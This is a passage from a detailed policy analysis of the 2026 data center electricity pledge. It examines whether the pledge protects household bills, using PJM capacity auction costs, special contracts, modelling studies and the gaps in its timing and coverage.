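Google's Capacity Commitment Framework is a template that the company brings to utilities. It calls for binding long-term contracts, upfront collateral and minimum payments that the customer owes whether or not it uses the power. Google says it first used the framework in early 2025, which fits the Indiana Michigan Power settlement that Google joined and regulators approved that February. If the Indiana terms are typical, the framework is fairly strict. The settlement raised the utility's minimum charge from 60 to 90 percent and requires regulators to approve any cut of more than 20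 percent in a customer's reserved capacity.

These principles closely resemble Commitment 3, and Google used them a year before signing the pledge. The pledge may matter more for companies that had no such policy. Even for Google, the protection depends on the numbers in each agreement, and a framework with a 60 percent minimum and a five-year contract would also fit the principles.

### The argument over special contracts

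Commitment 3 leaves open whether the "separate rate structures" will be tariffs or special contracts. Unlike a published tariff, a special contract sets the price for one customer and is often largely confidential. Wisconsin utilities have proposed both. We Energies proposed uniform terms for all its very large customers, while Alliant Energy asked the commission to approve an agreement with a single customer, according to WisPolitics.

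Martin and Peskoe, writing for Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative a year before the pledge, argue that special contracts can shift costs without anyone noticing. If a data center costs $100 million a year to serve and its contract brings in $90 million, the utility can try to recover the $10 million shortfall from its other customers in its next rate case. Few of them will connect the rate increase with a contract that the commission approved years earlier.

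Measuring cost differently in two proceedings can also obscure the shortfall. Suppose the data center's share of the utility's average costs is $100 million, but serving it adds only $85 million in costs. The utility uses the added cost in the contract proceeding, where the $90 million contract appears to earn a $5 million surplus. In the rate case, it uses average cost to divide the bill among customer classes, and the $10 million shortfall falls on other customers. Either method is defensible by itself, but using both harms those customers.

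A commission may not catch this. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 proceedings on special contracts with data centers and found that regulators frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few outside parties took part. Consumer advocates often lack the staff to challenge a utility's study, and confidentiality keeps others from trying. Commissioners may also be reluctant to block a project that the governor has already announced.

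Some states require even less of their regulators. Kansas lets its commission approve a special rate for the sake of jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi no longer lets its regulators review contracts between a utility and a data center. Mississippi's governor signed the White House's July addendum to the pledge, but the state's commission could not carry it out by reviewing those contracts.

In one example from Martin and Peskoe, Duke Energy offered a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper supplier. Internal documents revealed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other ratepayers. The plan became public only because the rival supplier sued Duke under antitrust law. The case is evidence that a utility may be tempted to shift costs this way and that such plans are hard to detect. It is not evidence of a subsidy to a technology company, because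 the customer was not a data center.

Utilities reply that their contracts isolate the cost of serving data centers and that commissions approve the contracts on that basis. Two studies by the consulting firm E3 give them some support. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the Amazon data centers it examined brought in at least as much revenue as they cost to serve. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) concludes that research so far has not found systematic cost shifting, but acknowledges that the risk remains. It also argues that minimum charges, exit fees and similar tools will be vital as data centers grow.

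This evidence makes it harder to claim that data centers are generally subsidized today. It is a weaker answer to Martin and Peskoe, who never claimed to have measured a subsidy and allow that a data center could in theory overpay. They say there is no agreed method for calculating the cost of service, and whether revenue exceeds that cost depends on how a consultant calculates it. Studies of data centers that are operating and paying also can't measure the costs that will remain if those data centers close.

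Martin and Peskoe recommend that states require new data centers to take service under tariffs, and many states have since moved in that direction. A signatory could follow their advice by asking for a public tariff in every state where it builds, but the wording of Commitment 3 fits confidential contracts negotiated in each state at least as well.

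## The guarantee that household bills will not rise

In Trump's proclamation, the companies "guarantee" that their data centers will not raise household electricity costs. The guarantee rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The companies pay for the generation their data centers need.
2. The companies pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need.
3. Nothing else about data centers raises household costs.

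If all three premises are true, data centers will not raise household bills. The pledge commits the companies to paying for generation and upgrades, but it can't make the last premise true, because that depends on how electricity markets set prices.

The premise about generation is doubtful whenever a company contracts with a plant that was already running, because the company pays for its power but leaves less for everyone else in the region. The premise about upgrades fails when a grid operator spreads the cost of new lines over many customers, as PJM does with lines that Maryland helps pay for. Even if the companies paid both costs in full, household bills could still rise, because data centers also affect the price that other customers pay for power.

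### How other customers end up paying

Suppose the existing customers in a region need 130,000 megawatts of capacity, which costs $270 per megawatt per day. New data centers add 10,000 megawatts of demand, and the price rises to $330. The annual cost is:

- data centers: 10,000 × $330 × 365 = $1.2 billion
- extra cost to everyone else: 130,000 × ($330 − $270) × 365 = $2.85 billion

The data centers pay the market price for all the capacity they use. Other customers use no more capacity than before but pay $2.85 billion more, which goes to power plant owners. A household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity pays about $44 more a year.

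A guarantee about household costs should cover this increase, because the household is $44 worse off whether the money goes to a plant owner or pays for a substation. The companies would have a good defense if they had promised only to pay their own way, since it isn't obvious that data centers owe anyone compensation for raising prices. A family that buys a house also pushes up prices slightly for other buyers, and nobody expects it to pay them back. High prices also encourage investors to build power plants, which should eventually bring prices down.

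### When new supply prevents the increase

If the data centers bring enough new supply in time, the price may stay near $270. If they open in 2028 and their power plants open in 2031, other customers pay the extra $2.85 billion a year for three years, about $8.5 billion in total. Delays like this are likely in PJM. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* attributes the slow arrival of new plants there to rising capital costs, equipment backlogs and delays in permitting and grid connection, and predicts no change in the near term.

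The new plants also have to be in the right place. When the transmission lines into an area are full, PJM's auction can set a higher price there than in the rest of the region. Power Magazine reported that, in PJM's simulation of its latest auction without the current temporary price cap, the price would have been $554.72 per megawatt per day across the wider region and $776.69 in the Chicago area and northern Illinois. A new plant in New Jersey would have done little to lower the Chicago price.

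Finally, the supply has to be dependable, because a plant that can't run when power is scarce does little to hold down the price.

The pledge doesn't specify when the new supply must start, where it must be or how much of it must be dependable. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has proposed rules that would. Its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would require a new data center to have a 15-year contract with a new plant in the same part of the grid, and the plant's output would have to reasonably match the data center's use hour by hour. Solar panels could qualify only if combined with batteries, and an expansion of an existing plant would not count as new. The monitor describes its design as consistent with the pledge, but the seven companies did not agree to anything this strict when they signed.

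Even these rules would leave in place the price effect of data centers already on the grid, as the monitor noted in an earlier report quoted by the American Public Power Association. The pledge doesn't address that effect either, since Commitment 1 covers only "new energy demands".

The monitor has also filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM may connect large new data centers only when it can serve them reliably. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) and its counterparts in several other states called the complaint "timely and necessary". Such a rule would solve the timing problem by making the data center wait for the power plant, a real drawback for companies racing to build.

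### The market monitor's estimates

PJM's capacity price has risen more than tenfold since the 2024/2025 delivery year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day that year and $269.92 the next. Monitoring Analytics, the firm Joseph Bowring runs, estimates how much of the cost comes from data centers by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without their demand.

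| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Amount due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Bowring gave Utility Dive the estimate for the latest auction in July 2026. Across the four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion total to data centers.

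A price cap has applied since the auction for 2026 and hides part of the effect of rising demand, so the falling amounts in the last column don't show that the problem is easing. Power Magazine reported that the latest auction would have cost about $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion. The cap covers one more auction, for the year beginning in June 2029.

The monitor's figures are the best available evidence of a wholesale price effect, but they probably overstate what other customers pay because they measure the increase in the auction's total cost, including the capacity data centers buy for themselves. For example, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found in its annual report that data centers had raised capacity market revenues for 2026/2027 by 82.1 percent. In the invented example above, the same method would give $4.05 billion, although other customers pay only $2.85 billion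 of that. The monitor's June proposal nevertheless described a running total of $23 billion as costs "imposed on existing customers".

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the data centers. According to RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply might eventually have become tight anyway, but more slowly, giving the market time to respond. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also cites the surge in data center demand, combined with global supply chain problems, as the cause of a 6,517-megawatt shortfall. In *People's Counsel addresses PJM Board*, published by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, David Lapp pointed out that PJM's own 2026 forecast shows "negative to flat" growth over ten years in demand from everything except data centers.

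Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that higher bills come mainly from how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They estimate that modeling errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and built its own version of PJM's model to make the estimate.

Boswall and his colleagues could be right about the errors and the monitor could also be right about data centers, because correcting the model and removing the data centers could each prevent some of the same costs. Suppose removing the data centers would save $6 billion and correcting the model would save $5 billion. Doing both might save only $8 billion, since either change alone would make supply less tight. So nobody should add the two estimates or subtract one from the other.

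### What this means for a monthly bill

The capacity price is only part of the cost of power. The total wholesale cost in PJM rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Capacity accounted for $13.22 of the $38.34 increase, and most of the rest came from higher energy prices. Monitoring Analytics (2026) cautioned that data centers had not caused all of the increase in capacity costs.

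The monitor estimated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs, or 9 percent of the wholesale price, Utility Dive reported. If suppliers passed that on in full, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more. The estimate excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission costs, so the full amount could be higher.

ComEd, the Chicago area's electric utility, told customers in 2025 that the jump in the capacity price would add about $10.60 a month to the average household bill from June. The monitor estimated that data centers were responsible for 63 percent of the cost of the auction that set that price. They can therefore account for much of the Chicago increase, but probably not all of it.

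### Paying for data centers nobody has built

PJM normally holds its capacity auction three years before the power is needed, so it has to forecast demand. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that did not yet exist, Utility Dive reported.

If those data centers open on schedule, their owners will pay for their share of the capacity, but if they don't, other customers will pay for capacity they never needed, at a price inflated by forecast demand that never arrived. The pledge doesn't cover this case. A data center that nobody builds has no "energy demands", so none of the signatories owes anything for it.

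Lapp raised the problem in an August 2026 letter to PJM's board, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). The letter noted that Exelon had cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts to 11 in about seven months. PJM planned to hold its next auction in December but usually finishes its new forecast in February. Lapp warned that PJM could therefore buy more capacity than the new forecast would call for.

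In reply, PJM's chief executive, David Mills (2026), argued that lowering the forecast would not affect bills, because the price would probably reach the cap anyway. For example, if the cap is $325 and a lower forecast reduces the uncapped price from $550 to $400, customers still pay $325. Mills may well be right about small corrections to the forecast. But the monitor's July estimate implies that removing all data centers from the latest auction would have saved $6.3 billion even with the cap in place.

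Mills had already accepted the principle behind Lapp's request. In an August letter to state legislators who supported the pledge, Mills (2026) wrote that existing customers should not pay higher capacity costs caused by large customers who bring no new supply. PJM's board had told its staff to leave additional large customers out of the demand used in auctions, beginning with the December auction. PJM included this change in the plan that FERC mostly rejected in October.

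By November, the forecasts looked even weaker. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover its shortfall, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that it might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Exelon asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the power is needed (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). That would reduce the guesswork but give investors less time to build a plant after winning a place in the auction.

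State consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its 9 December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. On 27 November, advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to delay the auction and to order a separate one for data centers. They warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results later.

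PJM replied on 30 November that this change was too large to settle in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). Its board chair, Paula Conboy, had also argued that leaving out data centers could lead PJM to buy too little capacity and make the grid less reliable. That is a serious objection to simply deleting them from the forecast, but a weaker one to the advocates' proposal, because a separate auction would still buy capacity for data centers and charge them for it.

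Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot meet the pledge under PJM's current rules, and that a separate auction is the only way to meet it. His claim seems too strong for a company that has a new plant running nearby when its data center opens. But it is fair for a company that relies on the main auction, because that company can pay every charge PJM's rules assign to it and still raise the price for everyone else.

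### A model of Texas

Texas has no capacity market, but data centers can raise wholesale prices there too. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The study, by researchers at Oregon State University and a federal laboratory, simulates the grid from May to October with and without the data centers. To serve them, the model adds the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines.

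In the main case, which used 2023 weather, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $15 a month. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for transmission upgrades caused the rest.

If the data centers paid for all of the transmission upgrades, as a strict reading of Commitment 2 requires, households would still pay 1.12 cents more. The increase remains even though the model adds an average of 35.5 gigawatts of new generation across the years tested. New plants help maintain a reliable electricity supply, but they don't necessarily return the price to its old level.

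The household increase fell sharply, to 0.92 cents, when the model could also build gas plants next to the data centers. Wholesale prices accounted for 0.46 cents of that increase. The result supports the kind of on-site generation that Oracle and xAI have chosen, at least for its effect on bills. It doesn't show what would happen if every data center brought enough supply to cover its whole demand, because the model built only 26.9 gigawatts of gas capacity at the data center locations.

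The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With weather from other years, the main estimate ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. When the model more closely followed the way Texas prices power during shortages, the wholesale part fell to 0.81 cents in the 2023 case but rose to between 2.34 and 2.89 cents in the other four years. The model also assumes that all data centers take their power from the grid, but Oracle's gas-powered sites in Texas may not.

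Many of the announced projects may never open, but the wholesale price increase doesn't shrink in proportion. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the increase was still 0.67 cents, 60 percent of the main result. Zhou and colleagues caution that their figures are not forecasts of actual bills.

### Evidence that data centers have lowered rates

Good evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centers modestly lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, which utilities fund.

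A simple comparison of states can't settle the question, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore looked for something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, because the fiber-optic cables that data centers need often follow those highways. After adjusting for population and economic output, they used highway length to predict each state's data center capacity, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower rates.

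The study found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household rates by 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. By its calculation, data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6 percent. That figure applies the estimate for the whole decade to the later years. The separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is about half as large and would imply a reduction of nearly 3 percent.

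The study gives the usual explanation that a utility can spread its fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. It found no sign that utilities were systematically shifting costs from businesses to households.

Highway length is only a fair predictor of data center capacity, especially over the full decade, although the researchers used a statistical test designed for this problem. States with long highway plans also tend to be large, and size could affect grid costs in other ways. When the researchers compared each state with itself over time, the effect almost disappeared, at 0.3 percent for each doubling. The evidence against a large nationwide increase before 2025 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular saving.

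Amazon commissioned E3's study of its data centers, and Charles River Associates did its study for the utilities' trade group. The two studies reached compatible conclusions. The funding is a reason to check the methods, but the E3 study has a more basic limitation. It compares a data center's payments with the cost of serving it, which tests whether the company covers that cost but doesn't measure how the data center affects the price of everyone else's power.

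### How both findings can be true

The simplest explanation is that the data in the study by Watten and colleagues end in 2024. PJM's first large price jump didn't reach customers until June 2025, so the study can't have detected it.

A new data center can lower a household's share of fixed costs but raise the wholesale price of electricity. Suppose the household's share of fixed costs falls by 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the wholesale price rises by 1 cent, the household saves 0.7 cents overall. If the wholesale price rises by 3 cents, the household pays 1.3 cents more. Savings are likely where there is spare capacity or where companies can build new plants quickly and cheaply, while higher bills are likely where supply is scarce.

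Watten and colleagues' theory predicts lower prices only if nothing prevents the construction of new supply. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could raise prices instead. As remedies, they propose delaying the connection of data centers or charging them the inflated cost of expanding the grid.

Rates could also fall in most of the country while rising in PJM, which is why the Charles River Associates study treated the mid-Atlantic as an exception. The study by Watten and colleagues is poorly suited to finding a region-wide increase because it mainly compares states within the same region. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price equally in Maryland and Pennsylvania, the comparison shows little difference between those two states. The researchers found no statistically significant effects when they tested neighboring states, but highway length was a very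 poor predictor in that test.

The evidence suggests that data centers did not raise household rates much in most of the country before 2025, but that they have raised them in PJM since then. Because the guarantee applies everywhere, it must also hold in PJM, where it is hardest to keep.

### Bills compared with what?

The guarantee also doesn't give a baseline to compare a household's bill against. The most obvious choice is what the household paid in March 2026, but bills change for many reasons, including storms, fuel prices and the replacement of old equipment.

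Suppose a household paid $150 a month when the companies signed and pays $175 in 2030. If it would have paid $180 without the data centers, the data centers have saved it $5 a month, and the companies have kept the guarantee even though the bill went up. If the bill instead falls to $145 because gas becomes cheaper, but would have fallen to $138 without the data centers, the guarantee has failed because the household is paying $7 more than it otherwise would.

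The words "will not increase" therefore make sense only as a comparison with what bills would be without the data centers, which has to be estimated. There are several reasonable ways to do this. The estimate could leave out all data centers, only those built after March 2026, or only those of the seven signatories. It could apply to the average household in the country or to every household in every state. It could cover one year, or allow higher costs now in return for savings later. Companies and critics could each choose the version that best supports their case.

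The monitor, which is independent of the companies, has shown that a baseline can be calculated. It compares actual auction costs with an estimate of what they would have been without data centers. But its calculations cover only capacity costs in one region, and they don't separate each company's effect.

### Anthropic's promise to cover price effects

Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, promised in February 2026 to address the wholesale price effect. It said it would work to bring new generation online to match its data centers' needs. Where that generation was not yet running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand had raised prices, and cover the cost. This promise fills the gap in the argument behind the guarantee because it covers price increases that can occur even when a company has paid for its own power and grid upgrades.

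Covering the price effect could be very expensive. In the invented example, the data centers pay $1.2 billion a year for their own capacity, and covering the price effect would cost them another $2.85 billion, more than tripling their total. A company that made the promise would have a strong incentive to bring new supply early, but the potential expense also strongly discourages companies from making it.

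Anthropic's promise still depends on an estimate, and the company did not give a formula for it. Dividing the effect among companies would be particularly difficult. Suppose ten equal data centers raise the capacity price by $60. Removing any one might lower the price by only $2, because the other nine would still keep supply tight. If each owner paid for its own data center's effect measured this way, the ten would cover $20 of the $60 increase, and other customers would pay the remaining $40.

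## Which companies, which data centers and by when

Anthropic's promise covers the years before its new power plants are running, but the pledge has no rule for those years. The pledge also doesn't specify which data centers the companies' promises apply to.

The five commitments do not all cover the same sites. Commitment 1 applies only to "new energy demands", so Google owes no new supply for a data center that was already running at full power in March 2026. Commitment 5, the promise to make backup generation available, makes no exception for older sites. The promise on delivery upgrades covers new upgrades even at old data centers, so if one needs a larger transformer in 2027, Google should pay for it. Commitment 3 applies "wherever they build data centers", so an older data center can probably stay on its ordinary business rate.

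A data center under construction in March 2026 was using little power, so its later demand is new in the ordinary sense of the word. The commitment concerns the company's demand and not the utility's plans, so it would be a weak defense for the owner to say that the utility had already agreed to serve the data center and had planned the supply.

Expansions are harder to classify as new or existing demand. Suppose a data center has a contract for 500 megawatts but was using only 300 when the companies signed the pledge. Its use rises to 500 as its owner installs more servers. Power plants then have to produce another 200 megawatts, but the owner may have been paying to reserve that capacity for years.

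A company might also close a 100-megawatt data center in Oregon and open another of the same size in Virginia. Its total demand would not change, so it could claim that Commitment 1 requires nothing of it, even though Virginia's grid would have another 100 megawatts to serve. The commitment protects ratepayers in this case only if someone counts new demand separately for each grid.

### Leased buildings and rented servers

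Technology companies lease some of the data centers they use. Suppose one of the seven signatories leases a 200-megawatt building from a developer. The developer holds the contract with the utility, pays the electricity bill and passes the cost on to its tenant. If the developer has not signed the pledge, it owes only what its utility contract requires. The table shows what the tenant has promised and what the developer would add by signing.

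| Cost or duty | Tenant that signed in March | Developer, if it also signs |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | Probably covered, because the tenant's servers use the power | Covered, if the building's use counts as the developer's demand |
| Delivery upgrades | Unclear, because a leased building may not be one of "their data centers" | Covered |
| Unused power | Probably not covered, because the tenant has no rate with the utility | Covered, at whatever rate the developer negotiates |
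| Backup generators | Covered only if the tenant controls them | Covered "whenever possible" |

The gap on unused power could be expensive. Say the developer's utility contract lasts 14 years and has a minimum charge of 80 percent, at the earlier illustrative price of $10,000 per megawatt per month. The developer owes at least:

200 MW × 0.8 × $10,000 × 12 = $19.2 million a year

If the tenant's lease lasts only ten years and no new tenant replaces it, the developer still owes $76.8 million for the last four years. The original tenant has paid everything its lease required and has probably kept Commitment 3. If the developer goes bankrupt, the utility can use any collateral it holds, and other customers may have to cover the rest.

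A tenant could close this gap by guaranteeing the developer's payments for the full 14 years, much as a financial sponsor must co-sign the contract under AEP Ohio's tariff. The pledge does not require such a guarantee.

A signatory's connection to the electricity bill can be even less direct if it rents computing by the hour from a company such as CoreWeave, which owns the servers. The signatory's software uses the power, but another customer's software may be running on the same servers a week later, so it is hard to count all of that power as the signatory's "new energy demands". If the server company has not signed the pledge, probably nobody has promised to bring supply for that data center.

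CoreWeave and three similar companies (Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) now appear on the White House list of organizations backing the pledge. That fills part of the gap but creates a smaller problem, because when a developer and its tenant have both signed, each can expect the other to provide the power plant, or both can take credit for the same one.

### The July expansion

Developers, utilities and governors joined the pledge on 23 July 2026, at an event at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Washington. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, reported that 23 governors, all Republicans, had signed, along with at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. By November, the White House counted more than 300 organizations. It labels about 200 of them as cooperatives (customer-owned utilities)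 and 48 as data center companies, including the original seven.

The new developers, including Digital Realty, Equinix and Vantage, matter most because they extend the pledge to buildings that the March signatories might lease.

In an addendum to the White House text, the governors promised to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", but they did not take on the companies' five commitments. Under that wording, if a state commission approves a tariff that leaves households with some of a data center's costs, the governor can say that the commission is independent and that nothing more was possible.

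The addendum also gives governors a competing aim, since they are to protect consumers "while developing the infrastructure needed" for American economic and technological leadership. A governor who accepts weak terms to attract a data center could claim to be serving the second aim. The addendum would be stronger if it committed governors to something within their power, such as proposing a law or appointing commissioners who favor strict tariffs.

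EPA (2026) describes the expansion as extending the companies' obligations to everyone whose decisions affect a family's bill, including "the electric utilities that set rates". Private utilities propose rates rather than set them, but they choose what to propose. A utility that took its signature seriously could ask its commission for a long minimum contract and refuse to offer discounts in confidential contracts. It would then give up some business, and with it some of the profit it earns by building.

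Cooperatives and public utilities have more freedom because many of them, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility on the list, set their own rates without a state commission. However, the five commitments are for companies with data centers, so it is largely unclear what a cooperative has promised to do.

### Who is missing

The addendum is weakest in the PJM region, which has the best evidence of higher bills. Only four of the governors who signed come from PJM's 13 states (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia). The governors of Virginia, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Illinois and New Jersey did not sign, although the governors of all 13 states had joined the January Statement of Principles.

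A state can protect ratepayers just as well without its governor's signature. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is not on the list, but in May he signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. If it works as he described, it gives ratepayers more protection than the addendum does, because utilities have to obey it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers, Boak and Daly reported.

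The most important companies missing from the November list are those that own power plants and sell their output in competitive markets, including Constellation, Vistra, NRG and Talen. These companies decide whether to sell an existing plant's power to a data center or build a new plant, and they earn more when capacity prices rise. NextEra and AES, which also own many power plants, did sign.

Anthropic is also not on the list, though its own promise is in some ways stronger. Where it rents computing from Amazon or Google, those companies' commitments should apply to the data centers. No grid operator is on the list either, including PJM, whose rules determine many of the costs.

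### What 80 percent measures

The administration claims the expanded pledge covers about 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. The White House also says the pledge protects 263 million people, three-quarters of the country, "when a data center is built nearby".

These figures describe how many customers the signers reach. If a utility with a million customers signs and changes none of its rates, all million can count as protected that day, although each still pays the same share of a data center's costs as before.

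Exelon has signed, so its Maryland customers presumably count toward the White House's 80 percent figure. That figure concerns data centers built nearby, but these customers may still have to pay for transmission lines that serve data centers in Virginia.

The 80 percent figure also barely changed between July and November, while the list grew from fewer than 200 companies to more than 300 organizations. This suggests that most of the later signers are small. The share of planned data center demand that comes from signers would be a better measure of the pledge's reach. Measuring how well it protects ratepayers would require examining rates and contracts.

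### A promise without dates

The pledge has no start date, milestones or end date. If a company opens a 600-megawatt data center in 2028 and its new power plant opens in 2031, the text can be read to mean that the company kept Commitment 1, kept it late, or broke it for three years. A company whose plant never opens can keep saying that the plant is on the way.

The promise to lower electricity costs "in the long term" is equally vague about timing. At the July event, Trump said household bills would come down. Boak and Daly also cited an estimate by ICF, a consulting company, that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. If bills rose for several years and then fell, both predictions could come true and the companies could still claim to have kept their promise.

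The pledge mentions none of three simple rules that would cover the years before new supply arrives. A data center could wait to open, cut its use when power is short, or compensate other customers for higher prices. PJM's market monitor wants data centers to wait. In October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to require cuts. Anthropic has promised a form of compensation.

The gap can be long because a data center often takes less time to build than the power equipment that serves it. xAI says it opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days in 2024 by converting an old factory. New campuses generally take longer, but are often still faster to build than a large power plant or transmission line.

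Some on-site generation can be ready quickly. Bloom Energy promised Oracle fuel cells within 90 days, but buyers of large gas turbines may face a long wait before construction starts. A new grid connection in Texas can take five to seven years. Charges for the transmission projects in Maryland's complaint will not peak until 2033.

Reactors usually take the longest. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, each took about a decade to build. Meta's nuclear agreements run to 2035. A data center that opens in 2028 and relies on a reactor due in 2035 needs another source of power for seven years. Because the pledge has no deadline, Meta can count a future reactor toward Commitment 1, just as Oracle can count a gas engine that is already running.

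Howland reported that PJM had proposed a one-year review. Faster paperwork of this kind would help a little, but it would not shorten construction.

### PJM's emergency auction

PJM's planned emergency auction, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, shows how hard it is to close this gap even with deadlines. In December 2025, PJM failed to buy enough capacity in its regular auction to meet its reliability standard. On 16 January 2026, hours after the administration and the governors called for an emergency auction, PJM's board proposed its own plan to buy more, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability* (2026).

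The administration wanted the auction by September 2026, but PJM initially scheduled it for March 2027. Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls, Co-Located AI Generation* reports that in April FERC's commissioners sharply criticized that date. PJM then moved the auction up to September.

By July, PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2028 had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of its target. The board's decision letter, PJM (2026), set the amount to buy at this shortfall minus any new supply that companies arranged for themselves. A signatory that contracts with a new plant in the region can therefore reduce what PJM has to buy.

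PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the July terms. PJM would pay new plants for up to 15 years, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. If it bought the whole shortfall at that price, the payments would be:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 = $1.4 billion a year

Unlike the pledge, the plan sets a deadline. The plants must be running by 1 June 2032, four years after the shortage is due to begin, though PJM would favor those that could start sooner. A plant that missed its commitments could owe penalties for up to three years, unless a delay in network upgrades was the only cause.

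PJM is also helping data center companies find new power plants to contract with directly. It requested proposals in June and expected to keep matching buyers with sellers for six to nine months after the first matches in August. This is a practical way for a signatory to keep Commitment 1, but the company still has to wait for the plant to be built.

### FERC's objections and the new date

PJM planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October. On 29 September, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC ordered further written arguments on how to divide the cost, how much collateral load-serving entities should post, and what happens when a transmission owner leaves PJM. It encouraged PJM to file a new proposal instead of waiting for that process to finish. FERC's chair called the situation at PJM a "mess" (Howland, 2026,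 *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) called FERC's recommendations consistent with the pledge and urged PJM to let large customers "build, bring, or buy the capacity needed to serve them". The pledge uses the word "capacity" only for the extra supply that companies will add for the public "where possible". The department applies the word to the power that data centers themselves need, and so reads into the pledge the requirement that matters most during a shortage.

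The department also wanted someone to track whether each project opened, shrank or disappeared, so that the customers responsible for new generation would pay for it. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, called the filing rare. This kind of tracking would also help with the pledge, because a company's promised supply can be judged only against the date and size of its data center.

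PJM filed an amended plan on 29 October that changes how the cost is divided (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). The July plan had used each area's share of all forecast growth in demand. The new plan uses only growth from large customers, measured from the actual summer peak in 2026 to the forecast for the year beginning in June 2028.

The difference can be large. Suppose two areas share a cost of $100 million a year:

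| | Growth from data centers | Other growth | Share under July plan | Share under October plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 900 MW | 100 MW | $71 million | $90 million |
| Area B | 100 MW | 300 MW | $29 million | $10 million |

Area B saves $19 million because its new houses and shops no longer count. This comes much closer to the pledge's principle that data centers should pay, but each state would still have to make sure that data centers, not households, paid the charge. The new shares still depend on a forecast, so an area could pay for data centers that never open.

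Under the amended plan, a load-serving entity that leaves PJM remains responsible for its charges. The plan also removes an exemption for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives. PJM would now open the auction on 1 March 2027, the month its critics had rejected as too late, and announce the results on 10 May. FERC normally rules on such filings within 60 days, in this case by 28 December.

Under the July schedule, PJM would have chosen the new plants before its next regular auction, now due on 9 December. Because of the delay, it will choose them in May, too late to lower the price in that auction.

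PJM may also buy very little. Howland reported a Jefferies estimate of 630 megawatts, which reflects utilities' lower forecasts and is 9 percent of the original shortfall. At the maximum price, that amount would cost about $128 million a year instead of $1.4 billion.

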